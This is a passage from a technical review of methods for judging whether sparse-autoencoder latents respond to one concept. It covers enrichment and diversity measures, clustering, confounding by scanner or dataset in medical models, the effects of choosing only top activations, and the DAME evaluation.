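| A latent with low diversity must be monosemantic | A latent responds to dates and to drug doses, and most strongly to both together. Its top 50 inputs are nearly identical prescription lines, although a date or a dose alone also activates it. |

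The prescription example also shows that high enrichment and low diversity together do not guarantee that a latent responds to only one concept. If prescriptions are a cohort, the latent meets both conditions but is still mixed. A stricter threshold for either measure would not help, because the inputs with only a date or only a dose are outside the top set.

### A combined procedure

The measures are more informative as steps in a procedure than as two separate scores. The following order is a working suggestion:

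1. Remove duplicates from the whole pool, so that the base rates describe the documents that remain.
2. Rank the documents and compute every cohort's enrichment ratio and p-value.
3. Score the diversity of the top set and compare it with random samples.
4. Cluster the representatives.
5. Recompute the enrichment ratios inside each cluster.
6. Read examples from every cluster, including very small ones.

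For the first step, *SAEVerbalizer* treats two snippets as copies if they differ only in capitalisation or spacing, and keeps up to 12 distinct snippets per latent. This rule is simple but misses near-copies, such as the same form with a different name filled in.

For the clustering step, a general-purpose encoder may group documents by content that the latent ignores. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, avoids this by using the model's own activations and the weights of the neuron under study. For an SAE latent $j$, the equivalent is

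$$e = (x - b_{\text{pre}}) \odot w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and $\odot$ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. Adding up the entries of $e$, plus the latent's offset, gives its activation before the ReLU. The vector therefore records which parts of the input contributed to the activation.

Across the neurons of GPT-2 Small, multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. But tighter clusters are not necessarily more accurate, and Foote has only anecdotal evidence that these clusters contained fewer errors.

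He also gives a good reason to read the small clusters. One neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the common behaviour outnumbered examples of the rare one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 of the neuron's examples at random would miss the rare behaviour about two-thirds of the time.

#### A latent for citations and doses

Suppose a latent responds to case citations, such as "347 U.S. 483", and to medical doses, such as "500 mg". The pool starts with 10,200 documents, 200 of which are copies of court opinions. Of the top 50 documents, 34 contain citations and 16 contain doses, so the latent seems to respond mainly to citations. But 14 of the 34 are copies. Removing all 200 copies leaves the usual pool of 10,000, and 14 new documents enter the top 50, 5 with citations and 9 with doses. The top 50 now has 25 documents with citations and 25 with doses.

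The 25 citations come from 22 court opinions and 3 news articles, and the 25 doses come from 20 medical abstracts and 5 forum posts. Every document has a different source. Suppose two passages with citations have a similarity of 0.8, two passages with doses 0.7, and a passage of each kind 0.1. There are 300 pairs within each group and 625 between them, so the average similarity is

$$\frac{300 \times 0.8 + 300 \times 0.7 + 625 \times 0.1}{1{,}225} = 0.42$$

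and the diversity is 0.58. Linking passages with a similarity above any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 gives two clusters, one for citations and one for doses. In the table, enrichment ratios are in brackets.

| | Whole top set | Citation cluster | Dose cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Court opinions | 22 (8.8) | 22 (17.6) | 0 (0) |
| Medical abstracts | 20 (2.7) | 0 (0) | 20 (5.3) |
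| News articles | 3 (0.12) | 3 (0.24) | 0 (0) |
| Forum posts | 5 (0.33) | 0 (0) | 5 (0.67) |
| Diversity | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Enrichment alone would be misleading here. The p-value for court opinions is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, well below the earlier Bonferroni limit of 0.00000076, but the p-value for medical abstracts is about 0.000015, which is above it. A researcher who reported only the cohorts that pass would call this a court latent and overlook half of its top inputs. The diversity of 0.58 alone would not show that the latent responds to several concepts, because a single broad subject could produce the same score.

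Clustering reveals the two groups, and the ratios for court opinions and medical abstracts double because all of each cohort's documents are in one cluster. But the ratios inside a cluster describe only that cluster and are not new evidence about the latent, because similar documents often belong to the same cohort. A random top 50 contains seven or eight medical abstracts on average. If these formed their own cluster, their ratio would be 6.7, the maximum possible, even though the latent had no preference for them. A fair test would apply the same clustering to many random sets of 50 documents.

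Reading the examples shows what the cohort labels leave out. The three news articles also contain case citations, so the first cluster is about citations rather than court opinions in general. The forum posts suggest that the other cluster is about doses rather than medical research.

### How finely to draw concepts

The enrichment ratios are evidence against the idea that this latent responds to one concept, a number followed by an abbreviation, even though "347 U.S. 483" and "500 mg" both fit that description. News articles and forum posts make up 80% of the pool and should contain plenty of similar phrases, like "30 km", but they supply only 8 of the top 50 documents.

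The labelling instructions also influence whether a unit appears to respond to one concept or several. The instructions in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tell the language model to look for "overarching concepts" and not to quote words from the texts. For one unit, the model mentioned "units of time" for almost every cluster, and the researchers treat the unit as monosemantic.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives its model almost the opposite instructions. The model must name the most specific concept that nearly all the examples share and quote the shared word, or else answer "No coherent concept." If the time unit's examples mention minutes, hours and days, it would count as monosemantic under one set of instructions and incoherent under the other.

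The same difficulty arises with metadata. ImageNet, the image collection that *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses for class purity, has about 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. A latent that fired equally on every dog breed and nothing else would have a class purity below 1%, although most people would say it responds to one concept. If the researcher merged the breeds into a single "dog" class, the latent's purity would be 100%.

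#### The case for treating a family as one concept

The best argument for treating related inputs as one concept is that no level of detail is correct for every purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these levels as real. By analogy, Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

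SAEs give some support to this view. Leask and colleagues recount how a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, splits in a larger SAE into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. They conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective. If someone only wants to detect base64, one latent is more convenient than three.

A family can also be easier to describe than its parts. Levinson (*MetaSAEs*, 2026) trained SAEs with a penalty meant to separate blended concepts. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", while the new SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. A language model then used each latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the blended latent scored 0.727 and the separate ones scored 0.681 and 0.174. The blended latent probably scored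 higher just because "the word too" is an easier description to apply.

#### The case against

The strongest objection is that a researcher who chooses the family after seeing the examples can always make it wide enough to fit them, so no latent would ever count as mixed. Any 50 inputs have something in common, even if it is only that they contain numbers.

Broad families also make a model harder to control. Switching off the Ajax latent, for example, would affect more than football. In one of Levinson's examples, an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 9B had one latent for both edible cookies and the cookies that websites store. Someone who strengthened it to make the model write about web privacy might also get recipes.

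The separate latents for "too" suggest that the model's activations distinguish the two meanings, but they don't show that the model uses the distinction. The penalty raised the average score on the automated test from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher.

A family can reasonably count as one concept if it meets two conditions. First, its description, fixed before seeing new inputs, should predict which of those inputs activate the latent and which similar ones don't. Second, the intended use should never require separating the family's members. "Units of time" could meet both conditions in a study of how a model handles durations. "A number followed by an abbreviation" fails the first condition for the latent above, unless the missing phrases turn out to activate it too.

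### Calibrating the thresholds

No fixed threshold for the enrichment ratio or diversity score separates monosemantic from mixed latents in every study, because the scores depend on the cohorts, $k$ and the encoder. Researchers need to calibrate thresholds on latents whose content they already know.

Comparison with an untrained SAE is a useful minimum check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Average MonoSemanticity scores differed little between them, whereas scores based on how well latents matched human annotations were clearly lower without training. An average over all latents can hide a few excellent ones, but a threshold that many untrained latents pass is too lenient.

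Larger SAEs also match annotations better by chance because they have more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

To test whether a threshold detects mixing, a researcher can combine the top inputs of two well-understood latents in known proportions. Suppose inputs for the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and inputs for different concepts 0.1:

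| Inputs from the second concept, out of 50 | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.56 |

If known single-concept latents have diversity scores up to 0.35, a threshold at that level would catch the even mixture but miss the mixture with five inputs from the second concept. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would catch both mixtures but would also flag some single-concept latents.

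Words with several meanings also provide known mixtures, and the sentence pairs that Minegishi and colleagues used would work here. Synthetic data offer more control. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations built from known features. Its standard version has 16,384 features, 10,880 of which form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. A researcher could check whether a threshold distinguishes a latent that covers one branch of a tree, like a family of related concepts, from a latent that mixes features from unrelated trees. Because the data contain no text, thresholds for a sentence encoder would still need real examples.

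Tests of this kind can expose serious faults in a measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a standard set of benchmarks using the synthetic data and SAEs saved at different stages of training. At some settings, two of the scores fell with more training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Explanations written by a language model can't safely replace known content. Mencattini and colleagues derived how a measure of mixing should change with an SAE's sparsity and reconstruction error. For one group of SAEs, a score based on such explanations put 89% of the relevant pairs in the wrong order. This is a good reason not to set thresholds by agreement with a language model alone. It doesn't prove that the score is useless, because the theory describes the best possible SAEs, which trained ones may not be.

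## When a metadata group stands in for something else

A latent can be strongly enriched for a cohort only because it responds to something else that is common in that cohort. Statisticians call this confounding. Medical data are especially prone to it because hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients.

Suppose a study has one brain scan from each of 2,000 people. A memory clinic using scanner A supplied most of the Alzheimer's patients, and a general hospital using scanner B supplied most of the healthy volunteers.

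| | Alzheimer's | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Scanner B | 80 | 1,520 | 1,600 |
| Both | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Suppose also that one latent responds to a faint noise pattern that only scanner A produces. Its top 50 scans all come from scanner A, where 80% of the people have Alzheimer's, so about 40 of the 50 will be from people with the disease. The enrichment ratio for Alzheimer's is 0.80/0.20 = 4, and the p-value is below $10^{-18}$. This result would survive any correction for multiple testing, even though the latent doesn't respond to Alzheimer's itself.

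### Stratifying and matching

Stratifying means making the comparison separately for each scanner. Among scanner A's scans, the base rate of Alzheimer's is 80%, the same as its share of the top set, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1. A working definition that combines several scanners is

$$\frac{n_c}{\sum_s k_s\,N_{c,s}/N_s}$$

where $k_s$ is the number of top inputs from scanner $s$, $N_s$ is the number of scans from that scanner in the pool, and $N_{c,s}$ is how many of those belong to the cohort. The denominator is the count to expect if the scanner mattered and the diagnosis did not. For the noise latent it is 50 × 0.80 = 40, which is also the observed count.

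A latent that does respond to the disease should keep some of its enrichment after stratifying by scanner. Suppose another latent has 30 top scans from scanner A, 27 of them from Alzheimer's patients, and 20 from scanner B, 9 of them from patients. Its unadjusted ratio is 0.72/0.20 = 3.6, lower than the noise latent's. The expected number of patients is 30 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.05 = 25, so the stratified ratio is 36/25 = 1.44.

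That looks modest only because patients are so common on scanner A that the ratio there cannot exceed 1.25. On scanner B, the ratio is 0.45/0.05 = 9, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in a million. The ratio for each scanner is therefore worth reporting alongside the combined one. The researcher can compute a combined p-value by shuffling diagnoses only among scans from the same scanner.

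Matching changes the pool instead. The researcher pairs each Alzheimer's patient with one healthy person from the same scanner and drops everyone else. The example has enough people for 80 pairs on each scanner, so matching keeps 320 scans and discards 84% of the data. Half of the remaining scans are from patients, so the noise latent's top 50 would contain about 25 patients, for a ratio of 1.

Neither method works if the clinic scanned only patients and the hospital only volunteers. Each scanner's base rate would then be 0 or 1, and there would be nobody to compare. The researcher would need new data, for example from healthy people scanned at the clinic.

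The result can also depend on what the researcher matches. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, trained SAEs on three models that processed EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. To test whether the latents respond specifically to alpha waves, a rhythm at 8–12 Hz, they compared the effect of filtering out that band with the effect of filtering out an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. On average across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing the alpha band changed the latents' firing rates 7.33 times as much as removing the other band.

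But alpha waves are stronger, so removing them distorts the recording more. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit until both edits distorted each recording equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42. They also tried dividing the original responses by the amount of distortion, which gave a ratio of 1.32, and by the energy that each filter removed, which gave 0.28. The last ratio would suggest that the latents respond less to alpha waves than to the other band.

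### Medication and scanners in GeoSAE

In Alzheimer's research, the most obvious confounder is age. Older people are more likely to have the disease, and their brains also change for other reasons. Nerrise and colleagues adjust for age in GeoSAE, their study of a brain-scan model called BrainIAC, by using partial correlations. For latent $j$, clinical variable $c$ and age $a$, the partial correlation is

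$$\rho = \frac{r_{jc} - r_{ja}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ja}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ca}^2}}$$

where each $r$ is an ordinary rank correlation. If a latent has a correlation of 0.30 with diagnosis and 0.60 with age, and diagnosis has a correlation of 0.50 with age, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0. Age would fully account for the latent's apparent link to the disease.

Each latent then receives the label of the variable with which it has the strongest significant partial correlation. At layer 9 of 12, seven of the 161 active latents received an Alzheimer's label. Without the adjustment for age, none did, because every latent correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

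The researchers next tested the latents against 31 secondary variables from their main cohort, ADNI, including vital signs, psychiatric history, lifestyle, medication and scanner details. They call this enrichment testing, although they report associations rather than shares of a top-$k$ set. The most prominent results were for Alzheimer's drugs. Of the 161 latents, 26 were associated with taking memantine, 17 with donepezil, and 20 with a combined indicator for Alzheimer's medication.

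Nerrise and colleagues point out that this fits the known effects of cholinesterase inhibitors on brain structure. Donepezil is a cholinesterase inhibitor, but memantine, the drug with the most associated latents, works differently. A simpler explanation is that doctors prescribe both drugs to people with dementia. A latent that responds to brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's would be associated with the drugs even if they had no effect on the brain.

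Comparing people with the same diagnosis and similar severity who do and don't take memantine would help to separate these explanations. Severity matters because doctors mostly prescribe memantine at later stages, and an Alzheimer's label alone doesn't show the stage. Comparing only people with the same medication would be a mistake, because medication is a consequence of the diagnosis, and matching on it would remove much of the disease signal along with any drug effect.

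The scanner's manufacturer was associated with 11 to 29 latents in each layer, concentrated in layers 10 to 12. The model's ability to predict who would develop Alzheimer's peaked at layer 9 and then declined, which Nerrise and colleagues attribute to scanner-related latents becoming dominant. "Dominant" seems too strong for layer 10, where at most a fifth of the 147 active latents could have been scanner-related.

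Layer 9 also has scanner effects. At least 11 of its latents were associated with the manufacturer, more than the seven with an Alzheimer's label. The partial correlations adjust for age but not for scanner, so some of those seven could be among the 11. A two-way table of manufacturer and diagnosis, like the one for scanners A and B, would show how much this matters. If each manufacturer's machines scanned a similar mix of patients, a scanner latent would not look enriched for Alzheimer's.

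### What replication rules out

Nerrise and colleagues also applied the layer 9 SAE, without retraining it, to 1,266 scans from 690 people in a separate Australian study, AIBL. The latents' age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis were similar in the two cohorts (r = 0.89). The activation strengths of the 16 most frequently active latents had a correlation of 0.97 between the cohorts, compared with 0.74 for a standard SAE.

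The 0.89 is better evidence about meaning than the 0.97. It makes it unlikely that the overall pattern is due to chance or to a peculiarity of ADNI alone, such as one clinic supplying most of the patients. The 0.97 shows that latents that activate strongly in one cohort also activate strongly in the other, which could be equally true of latents that respond to image blur.

Replication does not rule out a confounder that has the same effect in both cohorts. For example, if people with dementia find it harder to lie still, their scans will be blurrier wherever they are scanned, and a latent that responds to blur would be associated with Alzheimer's in the Australian cohort too. The medication and scanner findings have less support, because the researchers tested the 31 secondary variables only in ADNI.

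A signal unrelated to disease can replicate well. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested how well a simple classifier could use a brain-scan model's output to identify which of six sites had made a scan. The classifier scored about 0.9, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rahbar repeated the test on a second collection of scans from six other sites and again found scores near 0.9.

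Replication can still expose findings that depend on one cohort. Zare (2026), in *Cross-Cohort Spectral—Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, tried to use the outputs of five EEG models to predict how persistent the fluctuations in a person's alpha waves are. In 764 Korean recordings, the best model explained 23% of the variation. In 79 Latin American recordings, all five did worse than predicting the average. The second cohort was small, so this failure is weaker evidence than one in several hundred people would be, but anyone who had seen only the Korean result would have been too confident in it.

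### How much medical models retain about the source

Rahbar's results also help to explain where scanner latents come from. An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, identified the site as well as the trained one (0.956 against 0.948 at the deepest layer). Rahbar then shrank each scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 values and gave it to the classifier without using the model. The classifier scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex, and it explained only 7% of the variation in age.

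The site signal was therefore in the scans before any model processed them. Differences between the people at each site do not seem to explain it, because removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left the trained model's score at 0.94. Unrecorded factors, such as head movement, could still contribute. An SAE learns to reconstruct whatever is in a model's activations, so at least one of its latents very likely responds to the site. Finding such a latent is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

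EEG models retain the source just as clearly. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) combined recordings from 88 people in a Greek dataset with 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital, and trained a classifier on each model's output to tell the two datasets apart. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models. The AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random recording from one dataset above a random recording from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels, and stayed at 1.000 when both datasets contributed 88 recordings.

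Diagnosis was much harder to detect. When the same models had to distinguish healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia in the Korean recordings, their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.677. Simple hand-designed measurements reached 0.734.

Pooling these datasets could make an enrichment count misleading. The Greek dataset includes 23 people with frontotemporal dementia, and Zare's selection of Korean recordings includes none. The disease makes up 26% of the Greek dataset but only 1.8% of the combined pool. A latent that responded equally to every Greek recording and to no Korean one would have an enrichment ratio of about 14.5 for frontotemporal dementia.

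Stratifying by dataset would reveal the error, since the ratio among the Greek recordings would be about 1. But it could not help a researcher compare frontotemporal dementia with mild cognitive impairment, because no dataset in the pool contains both.

Calling such a latent a "hospital" or "equipment" latent also goes beyond the evidence. The two datasets differ in device, electrode layout, processing, population and mix of diagnoses, and Zare stresses that the test cannot separate these. Restricting the frequencies and standardising the amplitude of each recording made little difference, and the AUROC was still 0.999 for the one model tested this way.

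#### The same tissue under two scanners

A stronger design scans the same material on both machines. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each imaged with two scanning set-ups. Both images in a pair show the same patient's tissue, so differences in diagnosis, age or recruitment cannot explain a difference in a latent's activation between them.

The researchers trained an SAE with 3,840 latents on a pathology model's activations, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two set-ups using the latents. They ranked the latents by their weight in this classifier, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and trained a second classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

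| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, the two original set-ups | AUROC, four unseen set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology model's own activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All SAE latents | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner-related latents removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 latents removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small, and on one of the four unseen set-ups the original activations still gave better predictions than any SAE version. Removing 3,500 latents leaves only 340, so part of the benefit may come from having a simpler classifier rather than from removing scanner information.

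Witte and colleagues took the latents most useful for telling the two set-ups apart and looked at their top images from each set-up separately. These latents often responded to similar or even identical tissue in both. The scanner seems to affect how strongly such a latent fires more than what it fires on.

Suppose a latent responds to glands, and images from one of two scanners produce activations 20% higher than images from the other. If the researcher ranks all the images together, the top 50 could come almost entirely from that scanner, and the latent would look like a scanner detector. Ranking each scanner's images separately will show glands in both lists. It also avoids the opposite error of seeing glands in every top image and concluding that the scanner has no influence.

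### Cohorts that are too coarse

A cohort can also be too broad to describe what a latent responds to. In the study by Mallery and colleagues, where "atoms" serve as latents, four atoms drew nearly all of their top 100 documents from Wikipedia. The researchers read the top 20 documents for each and found four different subjects:

| Atom | Wikipedia documents in the top 100 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
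| 469 | 100 | Athletes |
| 327 | 100 | Notable people in general |
| 132 | 99 | Villages, counties and islands |
| 44 | 99 | Disambiguation pages |

A disambiguation page lists the different things that share a name, such as the football club, the ship and the Greek hero called Ajax. If Wikipedia made up 5% of the corpus, the enrichment ratios would be 20 for the first two atoms and 19.8 for the other two. These ratios would be correct, but "Wikipedia" would be a poor label for any of the four atoms.

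A finer metadata field would distinguish atoms 469 and 132. Suppose 10% of the Wikipedia articles were about athletes, and all of atom 469's top documents were too. Athletes would be enriched 10 times relative to Wikipedia articles overall. For atom 132, the ratio for athletes would probably be close to 0. This is stratification again, with Wikipedia as the stratum.

Finer cohorts have drawbacks. They are smaller, there are more of them to test, and they can overlap. Athletes are notable people, so atom 327 might be enriched for athletes as well, and a researcher would need to check whether it also responds to politicians and musicians.

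Even perfect metadata would not show how many concepts the atoms represent. Atom 98, another Wikipedia atom, had almost the same top documents as atom 469. A count of enriched atoms would include both, although they seem to represent one concept. Comparing the atoms' top documents would reveal the duplication.

### Missing labels and unrecorded concepts

Most metadata fields have gaps. Excluding unlabelled inputs from both the top set and the pool gives a fair ratio only if the gaps are unrelated to the cohort and the latent. Suppose that in another study of 2,000 people, 500 have no recorded diagnosis and 300 of the other 1,500 have Alzheimer's. A latent's top 50 contains 15 Alzheimer's patients, 15 healthy people and 20 people with no recorded diagnosis. Among labelled people, Alzheimer's patients make up 15 of 30 in the top set and 300 of 1,500 in the pool, so the ratio is 0.50/0.20 =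 2.5.

The true ratio could be very different, depending on the missing labels. If all 20 unlabelled people in the top set had Alzheimer's and none of the other 480 did, it would be 0.70/0.16, or about 4.4. In the opposite case, it would be 0.30/0.39, or about 0.8. Both extremes are unlikely.

A quick check is to treat "no diagnosis" as its own cohort. Here it makes up 40% of the top set and 25% of the pool, a ratio of 1.6 with a p-value of about 0.01. The latent may therefore respond to something related to why the labels are missing, such as a clinic that did not share its records.

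Sometimes a dataset lacks a whole field. AIBL has no data on hypertension, so Nerrise and colleagues could not check their hypertension results there. The Korean EEG dataset has 1,379 recordings from 1,155 patients. It does not identify which recordings belong to the same person, so a researcher cannot simply keep one recording per patient or shuffle labels by patient. The dataset's publishers do mark overlaps for one test set, and removing them eliminated 65 of that set's 237 recordings.

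Many concepts have no metadata field. Of GeoSAE's 161 active latents at layer 9, 122 had no significant association with age or any of the clinical variables used for labelling. Removing them slightly improved the prediction of who would develop Alzheimer's, from an AUROC of 0.746 to 0.749, so they were not needed for that task. They could still respond to something specific that the study did not record, such as an unusual fold in the brain's surface or a fault in the image.

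Researchers can sometimes compute the missing field from the inputs themselves. Mallery and colleagues separated their StackExchange atoms using n-gram ratios, which require only the text. For scans, a program could measure blur or brightness and sort the images into groups. But someone first has to suspect that blur or brightness matters. Witte and colleagues looked at maps of where in each image their scanner-related latents were active, and found that some fired on the empty background around the tissue.

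## What the strongest activations leave out

Even complete metadata describes only the inputs a researcher looks at, and a top-$k$ set contains only the inputs that activate a latent most strongly. By design, this set overrepresents anything that makes activations stronger. If a latent responds to a second concept at half strength, that concept might not appear in the top 50.

### Enrichment by activation decile

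A latent might fire on 5,000 documents in a pool of 200,000 that has the same mix of types as the earlier pool of 10,000, including 5% court opinions. If its top 50 documents are all court opinions about prison sentences, their enrichment ratio is 20, the maximum. But those 50 are only 1% of the documents on which the latent fires. To examine the rest, a researcher can sort all 5,000 by activation, divide them into ten groups of 500 (deciles) and compute the ratio for each.

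| Documents on which the latent fires | Court opinions | Share | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 50 | 100% | 20 |
| 1st decile (strongest 500) | 400 | 80% | 16 |
| 2nd decile | 200 | 40% | 8 |
| 3rd decile | 100 | 20% | 4 |
| 4th decile | 50 | 10% | 2 |
| 5th decile | 35 | 7% | 1.4 |
| Each of the 6th to 10th deciles | 25 | 5% | 1 |
| All 5,000 | 910 | 18% | 3.6 |

Court opinions are no more common in the weaker half of the activations than in the pool. The slight excess in the fifth decile has a p-value of about 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for ten tests.

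The ratios don't explain why the latent fires on the other 4,090 documents. If those activations are noise, the weaker deciles should match the pool's mix of document types and be about as diverse as a random sample. A second concept would often raise the share of another cohort, such as medical abstracts in the fifth to seventh deciles, or lower the diversity. Bricken and colleagues suspected that weak activations hid some of the mixing in their own latents. Other weak activations may come from related ideas. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

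The bridge latent's label also fits only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant the latent's inputs were to the bridge. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), points out that by those ratings, the text behind a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Its author estimated by eye from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of the latent's activations.

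One commenter on the post objected that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions, and proposed dividing the total activation on relevant text by the total activation on all text. If the ten deciles in the example have average activations of 10, 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and court opinions are typical of their decile, then court opinions account for 45% of the total activation but only 18% of the documents. Both figures are worth reporting, because the 18% is better for judging how often the label is right when the latent fires, and the 45% is better for judging how much of the latent's activity the label covers. Like the commenter's measure, the MonoSemanticity score gives strong activations more weight.

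Deciles are better than equal intervals of activation for this purpose. If the highest activation in the example is 20, the lowest of ten equal intervals runs from 0 to 2 and contains at least 60% of the documents. A display with the same number of examples from each interval would take only a tenth of them from that majority. The blog post criticizes Templeton and colleagues' displays for this and suggests printing each interval's share of all activations next to its examples.

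### How the choice of dataset changes the pattern

The top set also depends on which texts the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied neurons in an early Google language model. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets (Quora questions, two Wikipedia collections and online novels) and ranked each dataset's sentences separately for each neuron.

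The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set of sentences alone would have suggested a clear but different label.

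To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Some lists held the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some held the top ten for a random direction in BERT's activation space, and some held random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron lists, 27 of the 33 random-direction lists and 4 of the 29 random lists. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

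The result for random directions is more troubling for anyone who interprets top sets. There is no particular reason to expect BERT to use a random direction, yet the top sentences for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of the activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The most extreme sentences in any direction are then likely to be neighbours and to share a subject. Low diversity in a top set is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful latent if random directions have equally low diversity. The top sets of random directions would be a stricter null than random documents.

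Merging the datasets into one pool would not have solved the problem. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges did not overlap in 62% of comparisons. In those cases, all ten activations from one dataset were stronger than all ten from the other, so a merged top ten would have come from a single dataset. Ranking each dataset separately avoids this, as it does for scans from different scanners.

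Unusual inputs can also enter the top sets of many units at once. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. If most such outliers belonged to one cohort, many units would seem enriched for it. Counting how many top sets each document appears in would reveal this. Outliers did not fully explain the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

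Bolukbasi and colleagues found some associations that held across datasets when they looked beyond the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. They divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily across the groups. This is enrichment by activation level, for words instead of cohorts. In a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four, but almost none would by chance.

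#### Labels that fail on other texts

Labels for SAE latents can fail in a similar way. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested labelled latents from Llama 3.1 on sentences they had written or chosen. A latent labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, whose label described exposure to hazards and influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

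The first latent would look like a coffee latent in a pool of restaurant reviews and like a coffin latent in a pool of funeral notices. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate possible failures, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. The examples still show the value of testing a latent on texts that the original pool lacked.

Some of the latents examined were far more active on the marker that begins every text than on any ordinary word. One labelled "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques" had an activation of 100.5 on this marker. If a researcher includes the marker and uses maximum pooling, nearly every document will get the same score on these latents.

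The SAE's training data also matter because they influence which latents exist. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reported training an SAE only on chess data and finding only chess latents.

### Testing explanations on weaker activations

An explanation based on the strongest inputs can be tested on weaker ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* does this with a method called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation):

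1. A language model reads the 20 text sequences that activate a latent most and writes a one-sentence explanation.
2. The remaining sequences supply three groups, which the paper's appendix describes as the 20 strongest, the next 20 and the 20 weakest.
3. A language model acting as judge sees the explanation and one example from each group, and ranks the three examples by how strongly it expects them to activate the latent.
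4. The latent's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the judge gets the exact order right. Guessing would give about 17%.

The paper calls the groups high, medium and low activation, but "medium" is misleading for a latent that fires often. If a latent fires in 1,000 sequences, the medium group consists of ranks 41 to 60, which are in the top 6%. The test does not use ranks 61 to 980.

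DAME also doesn't measure how many concepts a latent responds to. A mixed latent could score well if its explanation named both concepts, and a monosemantic latent could score badly if its concept were hard to describe in one sentence. The paper acknowledges that a good score does not prove that a latent represents one concept.

#### What the quartiles rank

The method compares latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on a token. If the three latents active on a token have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers average each latent's dominance over all tokens, including those where it is inactive, and divide the latents into quartiles by this average.

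A latent's mean dominance depends on both how often it fires and how much of the activation it supplies when it does. A latent that supplies half of the activation on 2% of tokens has a mean dominance of 0.01, and so does one that supplies 5% of it on 20% of tokens. The quartiles exclude rare latents, because a latent must fire in at least 80 sequences to qualify, which is 5% of the paper's typical sample of 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens.

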